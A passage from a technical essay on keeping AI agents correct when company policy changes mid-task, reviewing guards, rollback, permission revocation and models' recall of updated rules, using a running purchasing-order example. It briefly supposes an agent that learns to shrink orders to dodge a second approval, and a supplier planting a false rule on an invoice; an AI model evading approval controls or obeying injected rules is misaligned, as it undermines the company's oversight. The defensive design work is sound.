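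The tests also need a written process to compare with, but an agent decides its steps as it goes. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) reviews existing methods for resuming or restoring a program from its recorded history, and concludes that none defines which edits to the program are allowed. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to check whether version 8 would have allowed each recorded action. This works for a rule that counts approvals, but much less well for a rule such as "choose a supplier with a good reputation", because software can't easily judge whether the agent followed it.

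### A risk score for each running task

The workflow tests return a yes or a no, but a new version may cause problems only if a task later takes a particular path. Platformatic's *Stop Pinning Everything* proposes the Workflow Upgrade Risk model, a score that covers this case. It applies to durable execution, the method of replaying recorded steps that Restate uses. Platformatic objects to pinning every task by default because most code changes are harmless to most tasks. For example, a new step at the end of a program doesn't disturb the record, but one at the beginning does.

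The model calculates two risks for each run:

1. Backward risk is whether the new code can replay the run's record. The software checks that the recorded steps form a valid path through the new code and that the recorded results contain the data the new code needs. All of this information is available, so the answer is exactly 0 or 1.
2. Forward risk is how likely the rest of the run is to fail because of the change. The software estimates this from completed runs. It works out how often a run at a given step goes on to reach the changed code, and weights the result by how serious such a change is likely to be.

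When few completed runs are available, the model gives a wide range of scores instead of a single number. Runs with no backward risk and very little forward risk move to the new version, a person reviews the uncertain ones, and the rest stay pinned to the old version.

Platformatic's example is an order program that validates the order, charges the customer, waits 24 hours, sends a notice, and archives the order. In the new version, the archive step reads a promotional code from the charge result, but only 56.7% of past runs recorded such a code.

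| Run | Position | Backward risk | Forward risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Before the charge | 0 | 0.43 | Review |
| r2 | After the charge, with a code recorded | 0 | 0 | Move |
| r3 | After the charge, with no code recorded | 0 | 1 | Pin |
| r4 | All steps recorded, with a code | 0 | 0 | Move |

The 0.43 for r1 is the share of past runs with no code (1 − 0.567). Runs r2 and r3 are at the same step and face the same change. The record of r3 would replay without an error, so its backward risk is 0, but the run would certainly fail when it reached the archive step.

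Purchase orders can differ in the same way. Suppose two $40,000 orders are both at step 10 when version 8 arrives, and version 8 requires two approvals. The first order already has both because its manager happened to ask a colleague to sign, while the second has only one. A test that checked only the step number would treat the orders alike, although version 8 affects only the second.

Platformatic tested the model on two sets of runs, producing 64,920 verdicts on artificial changes and 18,160 on 45 real workflow functions. The model never approved a run that would have failed. Of the runs it flagged as risky, 81.5% in the artificial set and 93.3% in the real one were unsafe, and the rest would have stayed pinned unnecessarily. It scored 50,000 runs in 0.72 seconds.

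These are a vendor's results for its own method. The perfect safety record is less impressive than it sounds because the company compared the verdicts with whether the runs would replay correctly, and its mathematical proof already guarantees that a correctly built model won't miss a replay failure within its scope. The company hasn't yet tested the model on real deployments with known outcomes, because other companies hold that data.

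A more basic limit here is that the model predicts whether a program will fail, and a program can break a rule without failing. Version 8 could change only the approval limit inside a single step. The old record would then replay without error, and the backward risk would be 0 even though the $32,000 payment needs another signature.

### Version checks and condition checks

Just before an action takes effect, software can check whether a policy change forbids it. A version check blocks the action if the policy or data has changed at all since the agent read it. A condition check blocks the action only if the facts that make it permissible no longer hold. Databases already support this kind of check when a transaction commits, so the main choice is what to compare.

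Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to measure the difference. It covers 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving a user a new role. In each trial, an agent reads some data and proposes an action, and the data may change before the action takes effect. Some of these changes make the action unsafe, and others are harmless.

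The system compares three guards: a global version check, which blocks an agent's action if anything in the system has changed; a per-record version check, which blocks it only if the record the agent read has changed; and a condition check. In one example, an agent reads that a new copy of a dataset has passed validation and wants to put the copy into use. The copy's record is at version 17.

| Change before the agent acts | Global version check | Per-record version check | Condition check |
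|---|---|---|---|
| The copy fails validation, and its record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit entry moves the record to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Monitoring software writes a note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation is a reason to stop. The researchers tested each guard on 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones in a PostgreSQL database. They also tried five hazards that the condition check's list didn't cover.

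| Result | Global version check | Per-record version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that led to an unsafe action | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless changes that blocked the action | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Uncovered hazards that the guard missed | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Without any guard, all 1,600 harmful changes led to an unsafe action, so all three guards were a great improvement. The per-record check blocked 80% of the harmless changes because Zheng and colleagues designed the tests so that 1,280 of those 1,600 changes altered the record, and the check blocked exactly those. The 80% therefore doesn't estimate how often such a check would block harmless changes in practice.

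In another of their tests, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents spent 0.3 seconds on each decision. The per-record check needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. A version check is therefore a reasonable choice if most changes matter, but a poor one if most are routine edits. A company's policy probably includes many rules that have nothing to do with purchasing, so checking the whole policy's version number would often hold up the $32,000 payment for no reason.

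### What a condition check can miss

The five uncovered hazards show the main weakness of condition checks:

- An agent deletes a file after another job has started to use it.
- An agent gives a user a role after the approval has expired.
- An agent puts a copy of a dataset into use after someone has already done so with a newer copy.
- An agent replaces a security key while another replacement is under way.
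- An agent gives a job more computing power after the quota has run out.

The condition check allowed all five actions in every trial, because nobody had programmed it to test for these problems. The two version checks blocked the three actions where the hazard changed the record itself. They missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, because the system stored that information in other tables.

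Adding the missing condition doesn't always solve the problem. The researchers made the file check look for other users, but this worked only if the other job had finished registering its use. If the job was still registering, the check passed and the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both operations had to lock the same record first. The two transfers in Peng and Wu's example overspent a team's budget for the same reason.

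A new policy is especially likely to introduce a condition that an existing check doesn't cover. Under version 7, the payment software only has to confirm that an order has an approval. If version 8 comes into force and nobody updates this check, the software will keep accepting orders with one signature. In a similar test by Zheng and colleagues, a condition check that read permissions from an outdated copy of the policy let through every action whose permission had just been withdrawn.

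A company can reduce this risk by using both kinds of check. If the policy's version number had changed, the payment software would hold the payment, load the new version's conditions and apply them to the order. A change to the travel rules would delay the payment only briefly, while version 8 would stop it until the second approval arrived. The method still depends on somebody writing the right conditions for version 8.

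A version check can also fail if the model supplies the version number. In one form of the per-record check, the agent's request stated which version it had read, and the database compared that number with the current one. Across 3,456 requests from three small models, 4.9% led to an unsafe action. Nearly all of these came from Phi-4-mini, which wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. If the model read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then raised the record to version 18, the outdated request would look current.

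When the surrounding software recorded the version number as the agent read the data, no unsafe actions got through. The largest models in the study, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, made far fewer of these errors, so the 4.9% figure may not hold for the strongest current models. Even so, I see no good reason to rely on a model for the version number when ordinary software can record it.

Condition checks also have an advantage after an action is blocked, because they can report what went wrong. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that had become unsafe and measured how often the models tried to repeat them.

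| What the model received after the block | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| A message that the version had changed, with possibly outdated data | 48.2% |
| The same message, with current data | 26.6% |
| A message that a condition had failed, with current data | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The researchers kept the guard in place throughout, so repeated attempts added work without causing harm. Explained refusals also led to fewer repeated attempts in the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues.

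### When checking is worth its cost

Checking takes some effort, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To see when it is worthwhile, we can compare three ways of handling one running task when the policy changes. The figures are invented:

- The change matters to the task with probability p = 0.2.
- If the change matters and the task finishes under the old policy, the company loses L = $20,000.
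- Stopping the task costs S = $3,000, including the cost of undoing finished steps.
- Checking whether the change matters costs C = $200.
- The check misses m = 5% of the cases in which the change matters, and never stops a task needlessly.

| Approach | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old policy | 0.2 × $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Stop at any change | $3,000 every time | $3,000 |
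| Check, and stop only if the change matters | $200 + 0.2 × (0.95 × $3,000 + 0.05 × $20,000) | $970 |

Checking costs less than a third as much as stopping every time. With the other figures unchanged, it would still be the cheapest approach if the check cost $2,200, or if it missed 60% of the cases that matter.

The probability that the change matters is more important. Finishing under the old policy is cheaper than checking when:

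pL < C + p[(1 − m)S + mL]

Solving for p gives:

p < C / [(1 − m)(L − S)] = 200 / (0.95 × 17,000) ≈ 1.2%

The snapshot rule is therefore cheapest only if fewer than about one change in 80 matters to the task. A new format for order reports could easily meet this test, but a new approval rule for purchases almost certainly wouldn't. Stopping the task without a check is cheapest when p is above about 73%. A ban on the order's own supplier would qualify, since a check would nearly always find that the ban affects the task.

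The result is much more sensitive to needless stops, which the calculation has so far left out. Suppose the check also stopped 80% of the tasks to which the change doesn't matter, as the per-record check did in ShiftGuard's tests. This would add 0.8 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $1,920 and raise the total from $970 to $2,890, only $110 less than stopping every task. A precise condition check is therefore very valuable if stopping is expensive. If the company only had to pause the task for an hour, needless stops would matter far less and a simple version check might be good enough.

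An average can also hide how the misses are distributed. The calculation treats misses as independent, but the five uncovered hazards got through in every trial. If the check for version 8 lacks a condition, every order will be checked without it. With ten orders running at once, the company could make the same $20,000 mistake ten times and lose $200,000. A person could catch some of these errors by examining one or two of the orders that passed the check before the agent pays for any of them.

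## What to do with work already done under the old policy

When a check shows that a new policy conflicts with a step the agent has already finished, the company has to leave the step alone, undo it, or start the task again. In the purchasing case, the agent has already paid the $8,000 deposit with one approval, and the supplier won't return it.

### Sagas and compensation

A database can undo an unfinished transaction by aborting it. This suits short transactions, but if a transaction lasted for days, other programs would have to wait just as long to use its results. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, describe a saga as a series of smaller transactions, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a matching compensation, a later action that makes up for the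 step. If the saga fails after step k, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T₁ is the first step and C₁ is its compensation. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state, because other people and programs may already have acted on the finished steps. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have led the shop to reorder stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop then has to decide, based on its policy, whether to cancel its own order, whether to keep the customer's name, and whether to give a refund or store credit.

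A compensation is therefore an action with its own rules, which can also change during a task. Suppose version 8 requires two approvals for any change to an order above $25,000, including its cancellation. A purchasing agent with one approval could neither finish the order nor cancel it. Korth and colleagues also require a compensation to finish once it has begun, so the company should decide which policy version governs a cancellation before the agent starts one.

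Compensations can fail too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends recording the progress of each compensation, making its steps safe to repeat, and alerting a person if repeated attempts fail. It also suggests looking for another way forward before undoing anything. If a traveler has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, booking a different hotel is usually better than canceling the flights.

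### Four classes of action

How much a company can undo depends on what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Example from the paper | Example from a purchasing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Looking up a supplier's prices |
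| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Saving a draft order |
| Compensable | No, but a later action can make up for it | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Placing an order that the supplier lets the company cancel |
| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost | Making a payment that has settled | Paying the non-refundable deposit |

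An action's class can change over time. A hotel booking may be reversible until Friday, compensable until the day of arrival, and irreversible after that. A company that labels each tool once, in advance, would miss these changes.

Zhai and colleagues treat the agent's memory separately from its effects on the world. Software can restore the memory to any earlier point by deleting the history stored after that point, but it must keep the record of what the agent has paid.

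The paper's main conclusion is that an agent's flexibility is limited by how much of its work it can reverse. A better model can't unsend a delivered email, but a company can loosen the limit by changing the agent's tools or the order of its steps. Zhai and colleagues measure the limit by the share of a task's tools that have no effect on the world or whose effects are reversible. They infer that tasks with a lower share will contain more actions that are hard to undo. This holds only if agents use their tools about equally often, and an agent with one payment tool and one search tool might search 50 times and pay once.

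### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues use these classes in a procedure for changing a task partway through:

1. The software goes through the finished actions in order. For each compensable or irreversible one, a language model judges whether the action still fits the revised instructions.
2. The software stops at the first action that doesn't fit.
3. It undoes that action and everything after it, by reversing or compensating each step where it can. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
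4. It deletes the agent's history from that point on, and the agent plans the rest of the task under the new instructions.

In one test, an agent planning an event had finished eight harmless or reversible steps and then emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner. The user then changed the plan to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept the eight steps, took action to offset the email, and replanned the rest.

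The paper proves that this is the cheapest place to roll back to, given three assumptions. Let k be the number of steps the agent keeps out of n. The cost to minimize is:

cost(k) = cost of compensating steps k + 1 to n + value of the work discarded in those steps

The assumptions are:

- The steps the agent keeps are acceptable if, and only if, every compensable or irreversible action among them still fits the new instructions.
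- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

If the earliest conflict is at step i, the agent can keep at most i − 1 steps. Keeping fewer can't lower either part of the cost, so k = i − 1 is at least as good as any other choice.

Each assumption can fail outside the proof. Research has no effect on the world, but it can still become outdated. If an agent compared only the suppliers that version 7 allowed, and version 8 allows more, it may need to repeat the comparison even though no action conflicts with the new policy. Compensation can also cost less when more is rolled back, for example if a travel company charges less to cancel a whole trip than one part of it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't see it with their tools.

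In the purchasing case, if the $25,000 limit applies to each payment, the agent keeps all its work and needs a second approval only for the $32,000 payment. If the limit applies to the order's total, the procedure would require the agent to keep steps 1 to 5 and try to undo the deposit at step 6, but the deposit can't be undone.

Supplying the missing approval may be better. A second manager can review the whole order after the deposit, and the company can accept this as the second approval. The rollback procedure doesn't include this option because it requires undoing every conflicting action. But a missing signature is different from a wrong email, because somebody can often add it later.

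### What rollback achieved in tests

Zhai and colleagues tested the procedure on StreamBench, which has three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging a trip, and publishing a report. Each job took 12 to 15 steps. The user's instructions changed just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and every change contradicted that action. They ran the agent 1,008 times on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. A separate copy of the model scored how well the results, including email contents and payment amounts, met the revised instructions.

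| Response to the change | Quality out of 5 | Actions wasted per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything possible and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know about the change from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Rollback wasted far fewer actions than a full restart and produced about the same quality. The difference of 0.10 in quality could easily be due to chance. But including the scoring and the checks for conflicts, a run with rollback processed about 137,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with 117,000 for a restart.

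The benefit over simply continuing depended on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Continue | Roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Add a requirement | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| Add a restriction | 1.92 | 2.72 |
| Replace a requirement | 2.72 | 2.93 |
| Cancel a requirement | 2.80 | 2.94 |
| Change the priorities | 2.93 | 3.11 |

If a user asks an agent to invite the marketing team as well, the agent can send another invitation and leave the earlier ones alone. If the user instead lowers the budget to $5,000 after the agent has committed more, the agent can comply only by canceling something. Version 8 of the purchasing policy likewise adds a requirement that the agent can still meet for the $32,000 payment, but it may also impose a restriction that the agent has already broken with the deposit. The results therefore suggest that the agent should continue where it can still get the missing approval, and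 consider rollback only for steps that no later approval can repair.

The evidence for rollback is weaker than the overall averages suggest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rollback scored 2.07 and ignoring the change scored 2.08, while a full restart scored 2.48. The DeepSeek results are also puzzling when broken down by the share of reversible tools. Continuing matched or beat rollback at three of the four levels. Continuing's lowest score at any level, 2.78, equals its reported average over all the runs, which is possible only if nearly all of them came from that level. The size of rollback's advantage is therefore uncertain, and stronger models might replan better after a rollback or correct more mistakes without one.

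The tests also differ from a change of company policy in three ways. In the tests, users changed the result they wanted, while a new policy often keeps the goal and changes only what the agent may do to reach it. The tools were simulated, so no supplier refused a cancellation or charged an unexpected fee. Every change in the tests contradicted a finished step, but many policy changes affect only future steps and require no rollback.

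The scoring matters most because the judge compared each result with the new instructions, so an agent that finished under the old ones was bound to score poorly. But if a company exempts running orders from version 8, finishing them under version 7 is correct. StreamBench can help a company decide how to apply a change to finished work, but not whether to apply it.

### Actions already on their way

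An agent can also leave work partly done, such as a payment waiting in a queue or a subtask that another agent has accepted. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop this work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. An operator then cancels the task, withdraws its access token, and sees its program exit. But the message is still in the queue, so another program can read it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

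Each of the operator's observations is true, but none shows that the task can no longer act:

| Observation | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to stop the task | Subtasks, prepared actions and messages already sent |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
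| The company withdraws the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials made from it, and work that a service has already accepted |

Asking each service whether it has finished isn't enough either. One service might report that it has nothing to send and then send a message, and the receiving service might report that it has no work just before the message arrives. Both reports would be correct when made, but the task would still be running.

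To find such work, Zhu and Wang treat a task's authority as coming from an original grant, and they withdraw the grant in four steps:

1. The company records that the grant has ended, so nobody can create new permissions from it.
2. Every service that can carry out a protected action puts up a fence, a point after which it refuses anything that relies on the old grant.
3. Each service reports the actions it accepted before its fence and the messages it exchanged with other services.
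4. A checker matches every message sent with what happened to it, and confirms that the grant can no longer cause new actions only if nothing is missing.

An action can still go through between steps 1 and 2. The method records such actions but doesn't reverse them. If a service can't report what it has accepted, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

Zhu and Wang's method also avoids stopping more work than necessary. Suppose two departments use the same agent to check suppliers, and one department's permission ends. Shutting down the agent would interrupt the other department's work. But if the agent kept running, it might finish the first department's jobs on the second department's authority. The method lets a job continue only if it passes a new authorization decision under a separate, current grant.

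In tests without real outside services, late actions went through in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that only ended the grant. The services refused late actions in two runs that also used fences. These few scripted runs show the problem and a possible remedy, but not how well banks or other companies would cooperate.

Cooperation would matter in the purchasing case if the agent had scheduled the $32,000 transfer with the bank before version 8 arrived. Even if the company's payment software blocked every new payment above $25,000 that had only one approval, the bank would still send this one. The company would have to cancel the transfer at the bank, or, if the bank had already sent the money, ask the supplier to return it. It would be better for the company to keep scheduled payments in its own software and check them again on the day they are due.

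### Stopping old output while keeping useful work

When new instructions arrive, the model may be halfway through a reply based on the old ones. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that canceling the request doesn't reliably stop that reply. In 18 trials with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, users received 170 tokens from canceled requests because the text was already waiting in internal queues.

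Their system, RETIRE, numbers each attempt at a piece of work. When the agent's software replaces an attempt, RETIRE proceeds as follows:

1. It makes the new attempt current, which immediately blocks any output with the old number.
2. It stops the old computation at the next safe boundary.
3. It finds the beginning that the old and new prompts share, and checks that the saved computation for this part is complete and unchanged.
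4. It starts the new attempt from that saved computation.
5. It clears away the remaining data from the old attempt while the new one runs.

The old attempt has to lose write access to the saved computation before the new attempt takes it over, a rule that Zhang and colleagues summarize as "revoke first, preserve second". Otherwise, the old instructions might corrupt the new reply.

RETIRE let no old tokens through in these tests. In a separate test with a long prompt, the new reply began 17.1% sooner with RETIRE than after an ordinary cancellation and restart. Stopping the old work faster reduced the delay by 5.6% on its own, and reusing the saved computation reduced it by 10.3%. The researchers also replayed two minutes of recorded interruptions from coding agents, in which users often changed their instructions again before the old work had stopped. All nine final attempts produced some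 output with RETIRE, compared with three with ordinary cancellation.

RETIRE can reuse computation only up to the first difference between the prompts, so it would save little if version 8 replaced version 7 near the beginning of the prompt. Adding version 8 at the end, as Codex does with new permissions, would let RETIRE reuse nearly all of the computation.

RETIRE leaves outside actions to the agent's own software. It can discard an unfinished reply that proposes paying the supplier, but it cannot reverse a payment the software has already made because of an earlier reply.

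### Three endings for the purchasing order

Version 8 arrives after the agent has paid the deposit, and the agent asks a second manager to approve the order. From here, the order can end in three ways:

| Decision | Further payment | The $8,000 deposit | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second manager approves | $32,000 | Counts toward the price | The company has the goods for $40,000 |
| The second manager refuses | None | Lost | The company has spent $8,000 and has no goods |
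| An authorized person grants an exception | $32,000 | Counts toward the price | The company has the goods for $40,000, without a full second review |

If the second manager approves, the agent doesn't undo anything and makes the payment at step 11. The approval should cover the full $40,000 and state that the company has already paid $8,000 of it as a deposit. Otherwise, an auditor who applies the limit to the total might still count the deposit as a breach.

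A refusal starts a compensation, in which the agent cancels any delivery it has arranged, cancels the order with the supplier, and releases the $32,000 from the department's budget. It can keep its supplier research for another purchase. We assume the contract lets the company withdraw by forfeiting only its deposit. If it doesn't, the supplier may also demand a cancellation fee or even the full balance, so a person should check the contract before the agent sends any cancellations.

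The company may be able to save the deposit even after a refusal. If the manager objected only to the size of the order, the supplier might agree to put the $8,000 toward a $24,000 order. The company would owe another $16,000, and the new total would need only one approval under version 8. But a person should decide whether to reduce the order, because an agent that shrinks orders whenever it meets a refusal would soon learn to avoid the second approval.

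If someone grants an exception, version 8 doesn't apply to the order, which finishes on its original approval. The result resembles the snapshot rule, but a named person takes responsibility for this order. That person shouldn't be the manager who gave the first approval, since the company would then have no independent check. The payment software also needs a record of the exception that states the order, the amount and an expiry date, so that the agent can't use it for anything else.

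An exception is easiest to justify if version 8 was a routine tightening of the rules. If the company introduced it after a fraud, the goods may not exist, and paying another $32,000 to avoid losing an $8,000 deposit would be a serious mistake.

The deposit can change the second manager's decision even when there is no fraud. The $8,000 is gone either way, so the manager should now compare the value of the goods with the $32,000 still to pay. Before the deposit, the right comparison was with $40,000.

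| Value of the goods to the company | Best decision before the deposit | Best decision after it | Loss from paying the deposit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | Buy | Buy | $0 |
| $35,000 | Don't buy | Buy | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy | $8,000 |

If the goods are worth $35,000, the company should never have started buying them for $40,000. But once it has paid the deposit, finishing the purchase loses $5,000, while canceling loses $8,000. A second approval after the deposit is therefore a weaker safeguard than one before it, even if the manager reviews the order just as carefully.

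### What delaying the deposit would have saved

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls a step like the deposit a pivot transaction, the point of no return in a saga. The steps before it need compensations, and those after it must be safe to repeat until they succeed. Microsoft's guidance on compensation recommends placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks. The agent did so under version 7, since it had the only approval it needed and couldn't account for a check that didn't exist yet.

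If the agent had waited to pay the deposit until just before the balance, version 8 would have arrived before either payment. If the second manager had then refused, the company would have saved the whole $8,000. If the order had been approved or granted an exception, the delay would have saved nothing, and the goods might have come later, because many suppliers don't start work until they receive a deposit.

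Nobody knows in advance which of these will happen, so the company needs to estimate what a delay is worth on average. Suppose it could pay the deposit 6 days later. As before, policy changes arrive once every 15 days on average, and one in five matters to the order. Suppose also that the second manager refuses half of the affected orders. The chance that a relevant change arrives during the delay is:

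1 − e^(−0.2 × 6/15) ≈ 7.7%

The expected saving is then:

0.077 × 0.5 × $8,000 ≈ $308

Delaying the deposit is therefore worthwhile if getting the goods 6 days later costs the company less than about $300. For a $200,000 deposit with the same odds, the limit would be about $7,700. If the supplier won't wait, the company could offer to pay on time in return for the right to a full refund during those 6 days, which would be worth the same amount.

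## How well language models follow a rule that replaces an earlier one

The live rule and the safe-point rule both assume that the model will follow version 8 once the agent receives it. Payment software can enforce the second approval even if the model ignores it, but a rule such as "prefer suppliers with a good safety record" depends on the model to follow it.

Agent systems usually add the new rule to the text the model reads, as Codex does, and leave the old one in place. By day nine, the purchasing agent's history might contain version 7, a plan based on it, several notes that one approval is enough, and a single message announcing version 8. The model has to work out that this message overrides the rest, including a plan that may never mention the rule it depends on.

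A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier text as it produces each new word. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention includes every stored entry in every calculation and has no way to exclude selected ones. A model can learn to give outdated text very little weight, but that text can still influence the answer.

### What OpenAI's published rules require

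OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 versions rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If the model can't tell whether a user meant to override something, it should use its judgment and ask when appropriate.

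The ranking affects how a company should announce a policy change. If version 7 is in the developer's instructions, version 8 should be there too. Under the Model Spec, text that an agent finds in a document or a tool's output has no authority by default. An agent that finds version 8 in the company handbook should therefore treat it as information, unless the developer has told it to follow the handbook. This protects the company from a supplier who writes a false rule on an invoice, but a genuine change can also fail to take effect if the company puts it in the wrong place.

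### Acting after a permission is reversed

The Model Spec describes intended behavior, so tests are needed to measure how often models behave that way. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang and colleagues reversed the permission in each of 240 cases, so that half of the actions became forbidden and half became permitted.

| What the agents did | Forbidden actions carried out, in 240 cases | Permitted actions carried out, out of 120 |
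|---|---|---|
| Acted on a stored copy of the old policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the current policy first | 1 | 120 |
| Reread the policy, then passed a version check | 0 | 83 |

The design reversed every permission, so an agent that obeyed the old policy was bound to be wrong every time. The first row therefore doesn't measure how often agents rely on old policies in practice. The second row is encouraging because agents that read the current policy almost always followed it.

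The version check stopped the one remaining error, but it also blocked 37 permitted actions. It accepted an action only if the records correctly tied it to the current policy version and to the messages it was based on, and many proposals failed this test. A company would benefit from such a check only if one forbidden action would harm it more than 37 needless refusals would. That could easily be true of a fraudulent payment, but not of a badly formatted report.

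A separate test began with proposals that agents had made under the old policy. The version check rejected them, and the agents got an explanation of the mismatch and one chance to correct it. None of the 120 permitted actions went through, whereas agents that wrote their proposals from the current policy supplied all 120.

This comparison probably makes repair look worse than it is, because the repaired proposals had to pass the version check and the agents that reread the policy didn't. The 83 of 120 in the earlier test is a fairer comparison for repair's zero, although it comes from different cases. About 79% of the repaired proposals were valid for the current policy, but none had the correct links to both the policy version and its sources. The agents may have understood the new rule but failed at the record-keeping. Ordinary software could supply those links, and a second attempt might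 also have helped.

### New information in the middle of reasoning

A change can also arrive while the model is still working out what to do. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with mathematics and programming problems. In one example, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and a correction then changes the lowest score to 1. The test has four steps:

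1. The researchers alter a problem so that its answer changes.
2. The model starts to solve the altered problem.
3. The researchers stop it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its usual reasoning and insert a correction that restores the original problem.
4. The model continues, and the researchers compare its answer with the correct answer to the original problem.

The main tests used three open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The most common cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the correction is right and continues with the original version, even though its instructions told it to expect updates. They attribute roughly 80% of the errors after interruptions at the 30% mark to self-doubt, although GPT-OSS-20B showed it much less than the other two models.

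After the correction, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the hardest mathematics and programming problems. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also showed self-doubt. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models handled updates to easy problems well with the added sentence, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost up to 75% of its accuracy.

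Self-doubt can be useful, because a model that accepted any text claiming to be a verified update would also accept a false one. The company should therefore describe a change as verified only if it comes from a trusted source.

A typical agent would probably have less difficulty than these results suggest. The researchers usually inserted the correction into the model's own unfinished reasoning, but an agent such as Codex can receive a policy change as a separate message between tool calls. The models did better when Wu and colleagues put the correction in a new user message than when they inserted it without explanation, though slightly worse than with the added sentence.

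It is also unclear whether newer commercial models have overcome the problem, because their providers don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues approximated this with GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its internal reasoning and having it write out its thoughts in its answer. Self-doubt appeared again, but this setup made the model much weaker than normal.

### Finding the latest of several values

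An agent may also accept an update and later recall the old value by mistake. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that earlier information interferes with recall of later information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested it with a long list that repeatedly updates the value of each of 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform". The model then has to give the latest value for every category.

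Accuracy fell steadily toward zero as the number of values grew, and the errors came from values that had since been replaced. The same happened when the researchers kept the text's total length constant, so length alone wasn't the cause. Adding notes that most of the earlier values were outdated and irrelevant helped very little. If models handle company policy similarly, removing version 7 from the text is more reliable than adding a notice that it has expired.

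Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models with between 3 and 300 values per category. As the number of values increased, average accuracy fell from 94% to 3% on the latest value and from 94% to 25% on the first. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest. The models showed no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of their wrong answers.

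Chattaraj and Raj give each model a score that combines its accuracy at all these levels, up to a maximum of about 188. Dividing the score by that maximum gives an average accuracy in which each tenfold increase in the number of values counts equally.

| Model | Score for recalling the latest value | Equivalent average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170.3 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 124.2 | 66% |
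| GPT-3.5-turbo | 120.0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 53% |
| o1 | 22.0 | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.5's results therefore make the 2025 finding that accuracy falls toward zero largely out of date. But progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-5 scored below GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older and weaker model. The study also found no clear link between a model's size and its score, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will do better and would have to test the one it plans to use.

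A single policy change is also far easier to handle than most of this test. Average accuracy was 94% even with three values in each of 46 categories, and version 8 leaves only one outdated approval limit. The higher levels are more like a department's budget, which might change hundreds of times during a long task. An agent should look up such a figure whenever it needs it instead of searching its own history.

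In another way the test is easier than real work, because it names the category and asks for the latest value. The purchasing agent has to notice, without being asked, that step 9 of its plan may no longer make sense under version 8. A test that uses a list of values can't measure that ability.

### Rules that disappear from a summary

The software around an agent usually shortens a long history by having the model summarize the work so far, then continues from the summary. This process, called context compaction, could remove an outdated rule, but also the one that replaced it.

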